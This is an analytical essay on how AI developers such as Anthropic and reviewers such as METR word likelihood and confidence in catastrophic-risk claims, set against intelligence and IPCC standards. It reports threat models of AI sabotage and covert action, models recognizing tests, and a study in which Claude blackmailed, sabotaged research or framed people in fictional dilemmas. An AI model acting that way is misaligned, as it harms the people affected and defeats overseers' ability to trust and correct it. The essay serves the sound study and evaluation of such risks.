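
METR also reported a loss of confidence without changing the likelihood. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. The reviewers wrote that this possibility "slightly reduced our confidence in the bottom line", but they still considered such reasoning unlikely and did not think it created significant risk.

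METR was less careful about the likelihood itself. It agreed that the risk was "low" in the executive summary of its review and "very low" in the body. Few readers would have minded in October 2025, but by August 2026 the difference between those two ratings was newsworthy.

METR also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which errors in the evidence would overturn the conclusion. This advice would fit well in ICD 203. Anthropic had already answered some criticism before publication. An earlier version of the review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, a few of them new.

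### Four risks in one table

Anthropic began issuing regular risk reports in February 2026 under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes them as reports that "quantify risk". The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, states its overall ratings in words:

| Risk | Overall rating |
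|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic also used "very low but not negligible" in a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that month.

The last rating in the table comes close to a paired label, since it gives a level and a remark about how uncertain that level is. The other three have no such remark, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic was surer about those risks or simply didn't comment. Two of the other risks are described as "not negligible", so the plain "very low" for automated research seems to mean that this risk is negligible.

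In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined the section behind that rating and again graded reasoning and information separately from its own agreement. It marked no issue as critical, which by its definition means it found nothing severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion. That is weaker than an endorsement, because the next grade down covers problems that introduce meaningful uncertainty about a claim but do not overturn the conclusion.

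It is also hard to say what the words in the table measure. An intelligence judgment such as "Northland will close its border" describes one event, and its likelihood is one number. A risk rating combines a probability with an amount of harm. Anthropic said its priority was sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent without sabotage and 3 percent with it, and the chance of such sabotage is 1 percent. The sabotage then adds

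0.01 × (3% − 2%) = 0.01 percentage points

to the chance of catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either the 1 percent or the 0.01 points, and these differ by a factor of a hundred.

For each threat, Anthropic's reports also consider both how much its own models add to the risk from other developers' systems and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second risk could be much greater than the first, but the table has only one rating per threat.

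### "Higher than for previous models"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rates the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". ICD 203 also requires analysts to say whether a judgment has changed and why, and Anthropic did both. It thought the model was its best-aligned so far, but also more capable and more often left to work on its own.

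The comparison shows which way the risk moved but not how far. If "very low" covers probabilities from one in a million to one in fifty, the risk could have grown a thousandfold and still be rated "very low".

Anthropic explained that confidence was one of the inputs to this rating. It separately estimated the risk that the model would attempt something harmful and the risk that the attempt would succeed. It based the first estimate on what it had seen the model do and on "our confidence in the reliability and completeness of these observations". Jackisch later proposed a similar rule for German analysts, in which lower confidence changes the estimate itself. Readers who then lowered their trust in "very low" because the observations might be incomplete would be counting the same doubt twice.

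In earlier reports, Anthropic had argued that a new model was probably safe because similar models had been. In the update, it gave this argument less weight because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. This is the update's best statement about confidence because readers can learn from it which evidence has weakened and why, but a busy reader who sees only the overall rating will miss it.

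Anthropic also changed what it was rating between February and April. Its February threat model for sabotage included "innocent mistakes" by models in high-stakes situations, but the April version excluded honest mistakes. One conditional forecast also became vaguer. In February, Anthropic wrote that if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, serious harm would be "highly plausible". In the April version of the same sentence, the impact "would be higher". Neither phrase belongs to a scale, but the February one gives some indication of the level of risk.

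### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the period up to July 15. The company now rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* led with the increase in risk and linked it to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic chose the designation "low", although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the same account in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explaining that Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased.

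An analyst following ICD 203 might have written: "The risk is very low. Our confidence in this assessment has fallen from high to moderate because recent incidents have made us less sure of the arguments behind it." (The confidence levels are invented, since Anthropic did not use such a scale.) That version leaves the likelihood unchanged. Anthropic instead expressed its lower confidence by choosing a word for a higher likelihood, so people who read only the headline could easily think it had found its models more dangerous than before.

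There is a respectable argument for what Anthropic did. When an estimate is close to zero, doubt about the reasoning can push it in only one direction. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent if the arguments are sound and 5 percent if they contain a serious flaw:

95% sure the arguments are sound: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%
85% sure the arguments are sound: 0.85 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 5% ≈ 0.84%

The overall risk more than doubles, although the arguments haven't changed. On this view, "very low" was the risk if the arguments were right, and "low" was the total once Anthropic had allowed for the chance that they were wrong. The incidents were new evidence about how far to trust the arguments, although The Next Web says that the company raised the rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence".

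Caution is a worse reason than uncertainty for changing an estimate. If Anthropic's best estimate was still "very low" and it added a safety margin, then "low" is partly a policy decision. If a regulator also adds a safety margin, the estimate will include two. Caution also made the Canadian analysts' forecasts less accurate than they could have been. Readers of the August report can't tell how much of the change came from uncertainty and how much from caution.

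Senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the change too. This became public when the company published a review of the draft by an instance of its Mythos 5 model, which had been given access to internal documents and messages. The model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". It would have been more useful to know how large each side thought the risk was.

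Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic said directly that its confidence had fallen. In a passage quoted by Axios about Model 2, an unreleased model that the company uses internally, Anthropic says it is "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. This direct statement is easier to understand than the report's other way of reporting the same kind of news.

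In the report's third change, Anthropic retroactively raised its February weapons rating from "very low" to "low". It had discovered that, for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not applied to conversations between its models and about 50,000 outside contractors. It made the change even though it found no clearly concerning misuse and thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

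This is a rare public example of a developer correcting an old estimate. The February rating included no warning that it might change, and it lasted six months. "High" would have been a poor label for it under the British definition of confidence, which considers how stable a judgment is.

### Adding up the claims

For the August report Anthropic arranged its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, most with a likelihood or risk word in the title. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out how they fit together. Anthropic divides the risk it covers in most detail into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

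risk = chance it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The post matches the claims to the parts of this formula:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | very low | no rating | somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | low (combined with harm) | low (combined with chance) | low |

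This is a real advance on a bare "very low", because a critic can dispute one part at a time. But to multiply the parts, a reader needs to know what the words mean. Anthropic calls unknown misalignment in a wide range of situations "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. On the American scale, "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. If "somewhat likely" means about what "likely" does, 55 to 80 percent, then 20 to 45 percent of the harm would get through:

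lowest: 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%
highest: 0.20 × 0.45 = 9%

The remaining factor, the harm if such misalignment occurs, has no rating and could greatly reduce the total. Still, a 1 to 9 percent chance is far higher than most people would expect from a "very low" risk of catastrophe. Anthropic probably means smaller numbers by "very unlikely" than ODNI does. If so, a government official trained on ICD 203 would misread the report.

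The "very unlikely" claim rests on four lines of argument, whose titles say "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice. Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose that, starting from even odds, each argument alone would bring the chance down to 30 percent for "unlikely" or 40 percent for "somewhat unlikely". If the four are independent, the odds multiply:

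(3/7) × (2/3) × (2/3) × (3/7) = 4/49, or about 7.5%

That result falls within the American band for "very unlikely", so the words are consistent. But if the arguments all rely on the same assumption, four are little stronger than one, and the chance stays near 30 percent. Anthropic's claims share the assumption that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. ODNI asks for the same kind of disclosure, which is more informative here than any of the likelihood words.

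Anthropic also says that the expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular situations is low, but "with less confidence" than its claim about misalignment in a wide range of situations. Ranking claims this way is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of "moderate". Mowshowitz agrees with the order and thinks the less confident claim rests mostly on the company's past experience. However, the ranking only compares claims within one document, and it doesn't show whether the more confident claim is well founded.

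Mowshowitz noticed another problem with the overall rating. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means more than "very low", the overall rating had to be at least "low", however the company's uncertainty changed. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to apply only to accidental misalignment. Its editors might have caught the ambiguity if the company had published a probability band for each word.

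### Thresholds and the phrase "cannot rule out"

Developers also make safety claims about thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company has said it will take further precautions. Thresholds can sound more exact than risk ratings but still need clarification. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for instance, refers to AI doubling the rate of progress, and in April 2026 the company had to clarify that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

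A model has either crossed such a threshold or not, but the evidence seldom settles which. In February, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold that then applied. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic plainly acknowledged that its confidence was falling, but its yes-or-no determination included no probability.

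In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered in August had been low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. However, "plausible" is no more precise than Kent's "possible" and could mean 15 percent or 60 percent.

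METR's reviews are clearer about how they were produced. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says at the top that the reviewers worked only from the internal report, that their review was "relatively lightweight" and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even without a label such as "moderate", a reader can see that the November review has the broader base of evidence.

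Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The explanatory page in the National Intelligence Council's 2007 estimates reserved "we cannot rule out" for unlikely events that were important enough to mention. A developer may use the phrase for a danger it considers unlikely or for one it considers as likely as not, since either would justify a delay. The phrase explains OpenAI's decision well, but it is consistent with almost any probability that the model has the capability.

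### A government forecast and a company's attribution

Some published claims about AI state likelihood on a defined scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre uses the Probability Yardstick in its assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks. In 2025, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, so a company planning its defenses could see that the agency took the possibility seriously. The forecast also has a time limit, though people could still disagree about what counts as "advanced".

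The centre has an easier task than a developer writing a risk report, because it forecasts what attackers will do over a few years, and events will eventually show whether it was right. The yardstick also works much better for probabilities around one in three than for the very small probabilities that matter in a risk report.

AI companies have borrowed intelligence agencies' confidence levels for their reports on misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic said that it assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a cyberespionage campaign. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases in seven areas, including influence operations, surveillance and scams, and in many such cases who was responsible matters as much as what they did.

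When a company attributes an attack with "high confidence" but gives no likelihood, it repeats the form of the CIA's 2017 judgment about Putin and the election. Readers will take the phrase to mean "almost certainly", and the company may well intend that. It could also mean that the technical evidence is excellent, but that linking it to a particular government depends on inference. The company often can't publish the evidence without helping the attackers, so outsiders see the rating but can't check the reasons for it, as with an intelligence agency's judgments.

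### Epistemic status notes

Many bloggers and researchers who write about AI risk open their essays with an informal note, headed "epistemic status", on how seriously to take what follows. A typical note might read, "Fairly confident in the main argument, but I wrote this in an afternoon and haven't checked the numbers." This resembles a confidence rating with an explanation, and it often includes facts that official labels leave out, such as how long the author spent on the work or whether the author knows the field.

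Epistemic status notes have no fixed vocabulary and usually cover a whole essay. An essay with twenty claims may contain three that the author would bet on and one that is a guess, but the note applies the same label to all of them. An author can also write "speculative" at the top and then argue for several thousand words as if the matter were settled.

The writer Gwern Branwen uses a more formal version. Each essay on his website has a "confidence" tag with a term from a fixed list, from "certain" through "highly likely", "likely", "possible" and "unlikely" to "impossible". He adapted the list from a 2008 thesis written at Mercyhurst, the college where Wheaton taught, by Rachel Kesselman, who studied the probability words in decades of National Intelligence Estimates.

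Branwen's "confidence" tag is meant to show how well supported an essay is, or how likely its main ideas are to be right, but the words on its list all describe likelihood. ODNI requires its analysts to keep these two things separate. An essay marked "likely" could offer strong evidence for a claim with a 70 percent chance of being true, or thin evidence for one that the author finds easy to believe.

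## What paired labels for AI safety claims would look like, and where they would fail

Branwen's tags cover only one website. Readers would gain more from a scale shared by many authors, because they would have to learn it only once. In *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax (2024) asked AI safety researchers to adopt the probability terms of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, especially in public statements about risk. Egg Syntax suspected that most laypeople who disagree with AI safety researchers are honestly confused. Climate scientists also have to explain probabilities on a controversial subject, and the panel's terms had the advantage of thirty years of use.

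| Term | Range | Term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| extremely likely | 95–100% | extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| very likely | 90–100% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| likely | 66–100% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| more likely than not | above 50% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |

Egg Syntax preferred these overlapping ranges to the separate bands on Branwen's list because researchers more often want to say that a chance is at least 66 percent than that it is between 56 and 70 percent. That is probably true, but with overlapping ranges, a reader who sees "unlikely" can't tell whether the author means 30 percent or 1 percent, a serious difference when the claim is about a catastrophe.

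Egg Syntax also wrote that the choice between "likely" and "very likely" expresses "your confidence level", but on the agencies' scales the two terms express different likelihoods. The proposal adopts only the likelihood half of the panel's system, so authors have no way to say how good their evidence is.

One comment under the post suggested putting a number or range in brackets after each term, as in "likely (75%)" for the chance that two fair coins show fewer than two heads. Readers then don't need a table to interpret the terms, and the experiments with intelligence reports support this format. Another commenter pointed out that British officials already use the Probability Yardstick, which has no overlapping ranges but makes fewer distinctions at the extremes. Egg Syntax thought the best argument against the panel's terms was that AI safety researchers may need to distinguish 99.9 percent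 from 99.99 percent, and suggested using plain numbers in such cases.

### Evidence and agreement

The climate panel's system for rating confidence is the main alternative to the intelligence agencies' system. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out its rules. Until then, the panel's three working groups had described uncertainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the group on physical science mostly stated likelihood, the group on impacts used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on reducing emissions described only the evidence and how far experts agreed.

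The IPCC now bases confidence on the evidence and the degree of agreement, according to its *Technical Summary*. Its authors consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, which may come from theory, data, models or expert judgment. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. They state likelihood separately, as a probability.

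Agreement among experts, which is not one of the three British criteria, would be hard to rate in AI safety. The panel reviews a literature by thousands of scientists, but a developer writing a risk report is often the only party that has seen the evidence. Agreement among its own staff is much weaker support for a claim than agreement among rival laboratories. The criterion would work better for published research, because a reader could see whether a second group had got the same result.

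*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) cites a study by Janzwood that found the panel's authors had broadly adopted the confidence scale across chapters and reports. It also notes that they mostly leave out statements that deserve "very low confidence", because the evidence is lacking. That is acceptable in a climate report, but a risk report that left out every poorly supported claim would omit some of the dangers that readers most need to hear about.

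The panel has also faced the problem that National Intelligence University raised about near-certain judgments with low confidence. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review, describes a warning that pairing low confidence with a very high or very low likelihood may confuse readers. The suggested remedy is to state the likelihood only as precisely as the author's understanding allows, so an author who knows little might write "below 10 percent" instead of "2 percent". For a catastrophe, though, "below 10 percent" may be too vague to support any decision.

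### A scorecard made from ICD 203

In 2019, a group in a US government exchange program with private companies turned ICD 203's nine standards into the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), a method for evaluating AI systems. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) explains how it works. Evaluators grade how well a system describes its sources, expresses uncertainty and so on, with much the same four grades used for intelligence reports. They rate the system and its output, not claims that other people make about its safety.

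Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two test systems, each with a version designed to score well on MAST and a version designed to score badly. They recruited 152 airport security officers to match faces and 25 intelligence analysts to investigate an invented terrorist threat. In the face-matching task, the high-MAST version showed how confident the system was and let officers look up details. Officers trusted it more (4.62 against 4.18 on one trust scale) and took about two seconds longer per decision. They were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the low-MAST version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

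The analysts who had the better version wrote slightly worse reports, but only 23 people finished, so the difference means little. A later paper, *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), reports the same pattern, in which more favorable opinions did not guarantee better results. Tests of labels on AI safety claims should therefore check whether readers make better decisions, because a label could raise readers' trust without changing their decisions.

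### Labeling a research finding

The three labels below are illustrations. The claims are real, but the people who made them did not supply the numbers or ratings and might well choose different ones.

Start with the claim that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well, carries over to very different situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar opportunities reduced this only to 15 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a person faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, reduced it to about 1 percent. (The introduction to the article gives the figure as zero.)

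The reasoning in the examples mattered a lot. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

It is almost certain that the advice training worked on these tests. The broader claim needs its own label:

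> If a developer other than Anthropic trains a model on advice about ethical dilemmas and publishes the results by the end of 2027, the training will likely (70%) at least halve the model's rate of harmful actions in tests where it acts on its own. We have moderate confidence in this estimate. Controlled comparisons support it, and two kinds of training material had similar effects. But all the experiments come from one company, mostly on its small and medium-sized models, and nobody fully understands why the training works. We would raise the estimate if an outside group got the same result with another family of models, and lower it if the effect shrank in situations that models could not recognize as tests.

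This is narrower than "very different situations", which could include situations nobody has thought of. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss. They chose models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in that training data. But a model might still notice that a scenario looks staged, which is why the label mentions that possibility. The forecast is also conditional, so nobody can score it unless another developer runs the experiment.

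### Labeling a trend

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues for a year, the horizon will grow by a factor of

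2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

and reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

A forecast of 270 hours would be a poor choice for a label, however. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same ability could then measure anywhere from about 117 to 620 hours. A forecast of the doubling time is safer:

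> METR will likely (60%) estimate a doubling time of 4.5 months or less on tasks with checkable answers, for public models released from December 2026 through November 2027. We have low confidence in this forecast. The past trend is well measured, but the trend over the next year depends on how quickly companies expand training and how much AI speeds up their research, and METR may run short of tasks that are long enough. If METR reports a doubling time above five months next spring, we would lower the probability to about 35%, and if it reports one below 3.5 months, we would raise it to about 75%.

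Informed people disagree about whether growth will next speed up or slow down. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing spending. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. A range like that is a good substitute for a confidence rating because it shows readers how far the estimate might move.

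The words "with checkable answers" have to stay in the claim. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at an 80 percent success rate and found that benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for real work inside the company and 41 times longer than Google's. A reader who took the label as a forecast about real research work would be badly misled, even if the author had chosen "likely" and "low" carefully.

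A steady doubling time does not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Labeling a catastrophic risk

"The catastrophic risk from this model is very low" is the hardest of the three claims to label, because it names no event, no period and no number. All of these have to be added:

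> The chance that this model, acting against its developer's wishes, will be a major cause of an event that kills more than 1,000 people before the end of 2027 is about 1 in 1,000. We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies on tests that the model may have recognized, on the assumption that the model cannot hide its actions for long, and on the good behavior of earlier, weaker models. The estimate already allows for these doubts. It would rise above 1 in 100 if we found a deliberate attempt at sabotage in real use, and it would fall if an outside team with full access to our logs searched for such attempts and found none.

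This would be much more useful to a regulator than "very low". The limits of 1,000 deaths and the end of 2027 are arbitrary, but a critic can argue for others, and readers could compare two developers who used the same ones. The sentence about doubts is meant to stop readers from raising the figure again to account for them.

Few companies would want to publish a label that puts "low confidence" next to "kills more than 1,000 people". It would make a bad headline, even if the estimate were sound and the developer had been more honest than its competitors. Companies would be tempted to write "moderate" instead, which is already the default rating in the intelligence agencies.

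### Probabilities below the end of the scale

That last estimate falls below the lowest band in ICD 203, which starts at 1 percent. The British "remote chance" and the climate panel's "exceptionally unlikely" both include it, but they also include one in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, a 1 percent chance means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means one.

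Authors can solve the wording problem by giving the number, as Egg Syntax suggested, or by adding bands that each cover a factor of ten. But they may not be able to estimate such numbers, and even the Canadian analysts' good record provides no evidence about whether they can.

Very small risk estimates also depend heavily on whether the argument behind them is sound, as with Anthropic's August rating. If a serious flaw in the argument would mean a risk of 1 in 100, a developer that reports a total risk below 1 in 10,000 must be more than 99 percent sure the argument has no such flaw. Few arguments about a new kind of system deserve that much trust. A number given with reasons at least lets readers question whether the argument deserves it, which they can't do with "very low".

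### Claims that nobody can score

If a model causes no catastrophe, the outcome fits an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and an estimate of 1 in 100 almost equally well. Each uneventful release favors the smaller figure by a ratio of only 0.999 to 0.99. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor, one would need

ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

releases in a row without a catastrophe, all with the same risk. Models change too much for anyone to treat 331 of them as repeated trials. And if developers were wrong by a wide margin, the evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

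Intelligence agencies make judgments that can't be scored too, but they also make hundreds of forecasts a year that can be. AI safety authors could do the same. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecaster concluded that 24 had been too low. By November, METR's highest figure was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the original forecast now looks better than the forecaster's revised view.

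For catastrophic risk, developers could forecast warning signs instead of the catastrophe itself. They might estimate the chance that an outside audit will find a deliberate attempt at sabotage within six months, or that a safety test will fail to detect a model trained to misbehave. These forecasts can be scored quickly, and a company that was overconfident about twenty of them would deserve less trust in its estimates of catastrophic risk, which can't be scored. The evidence is indirect, because a company can be well calibrated about audits and still wrong about disasters. Readers could also check, without waiting for a catastrophe, whether low-confidence estimates change more than others.

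### Results that already have intervals

An experimental result reported with a statistical interval usually doesn't need a confidence rating for the measurement itself. In January, METR (2026) listed a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. A label of "moderate confidence" would be a poor replacement for that interval.

But an interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. The 165 days came from METR's original set of tasks. A revised set gave an estimate of 131 days for the same period, barely inside the old interval. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty about human times widens the intervals for the horizons by 14 percent, and no interval accounts for the possibility that short, well-defined software tasks poorly represent research work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*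 addresses some of these doubts in prose. In May, for example, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's tasks at the time.

The confidence rating is therefore most useful for the step from the measurement to the claim. For advice training, statistics can show that a rate of 2 percent is not clearly different from 1 percent on the same test, but not how the model would behave in a job unlike any of the tests.

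Scientists who study ozone have combined the two approaches in another way. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) recommends replacing "statistically significant" with graded terms for how reliable a trend is. Authors choose the term from the p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong. They therefore all follow the same rule, which intelligence analysts lack for "moderate" confidence, but the terms reflect only what the p-value measures.

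### Arguments with many parts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of one about cyberattacks. It concerned the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do so, the developer must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five, and take the system offline within one more. The researchers gave these steps example probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent:

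0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43%

Four supporting assumptions, each with doubts of its own, brought the result down to about 20 percent. The researchers then asked how sure a developer would have to be of each of the seven parts to be 95 percent sure of the whole:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%

They expected such certainty to be extremely difficult to reach for any part, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

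The calculation assumes that the three steps are independent and all necessary. Barrett and colleagues point out that the steps may share a team and budget, so a developer that does one well will probably do the others well too. Depending on how the steps are related, the chance that all three succeed could be as low as 30 percent (100 minus the three steps' chances of failure) or as high as 60 percent, the weakest step's chance of success. The lower limit holds however the steps are related, although the researchers list independence among its assumptions.

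A developer can also add a second argument for the same conclusion. If the two arguments are independent and each has a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 4 percent. A shared assumption would remove much of that gain.

Barrett and colleagues use "confidence" to mean something closer to what the intelligence agencies call likelihood. They compare it to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times in 20, which an intelligence analyst would call a 95 percent chance of sun. The difference matters for paired labels because an author who labels each part of an argument needs a numerical likelihood for each one to calculate the overall likelihood, and ratings such as "moderate" can't be multiplied. The confidence ratings can then show which parts deserve more work, but seven ratings of "high" would not justify a rating of "high" for the conclusion.

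### Developers who grade their own models

Intelligence analysts are supposed to be independent of the officials they advise. They often come under pressure, but they don't sell what they assess. An AI developer that rates its own model's risk as "very low" with "high confidence" is clearing its own product for release, and it usually controls the evidence too.

Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to say whether they depended on redacted information.

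Intelligence agencies face the same difficulty when the reasons for a rating are secret, and METR handled it better than most of them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they can see how much of the case is hidden.

With paired labels, the developer, which knows the model best, could state the likelihood, and an outside reviewer could rate the evidence and give its own likelihood estimate. If the developer put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and the reviewer put it at 1 in 50, readers would learn more from the gap than from either number. Barrett and colleagues likewise want outsiders to search for flaws in a company's safety case.

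Reviewers would need to follow the rules too. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. This is almost a paired label, but it puts confidence and likelihood in the same sentence and gives no number for the likelihood.

### Models that change faster than the labels

Many national intelligence estimates look years ahead, but an assessment of an AI model can be out of date within weeks. METR says measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 test runs, and in mid-2026 it listed three well-known recent models it had not measured. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23 but appeared on November 9, after METR had published a broader assessment based on much more internal information.

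Writing a label takes little time compared with such tests. Working out the reasons behind it takes longer, but a developer needs those anyway to decide whether to release the model. A risk report might have five claims that would change a decision if they were wrong, and only those would need labels.

Barrett and colleagues propose a faster way to produce the numbers. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. The researchers had language models play the experts, so that anyone could repeat the process and read the reasoning. But models with similar training may share blind spots, and repeating the process would then produce the same mistake each time.

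Authors could also state when each label expires, such as "valid until the next model, or until March". When the next model is released, they would rewrite only the reasons that no longer hold. The label on advice training might remain valid for several releases, while the one on catastrophic risk would need review at each release. A developer without time for that review would do better to omit the confidence rating and list what it hasn't checked than to copy "moderate" from the last report.
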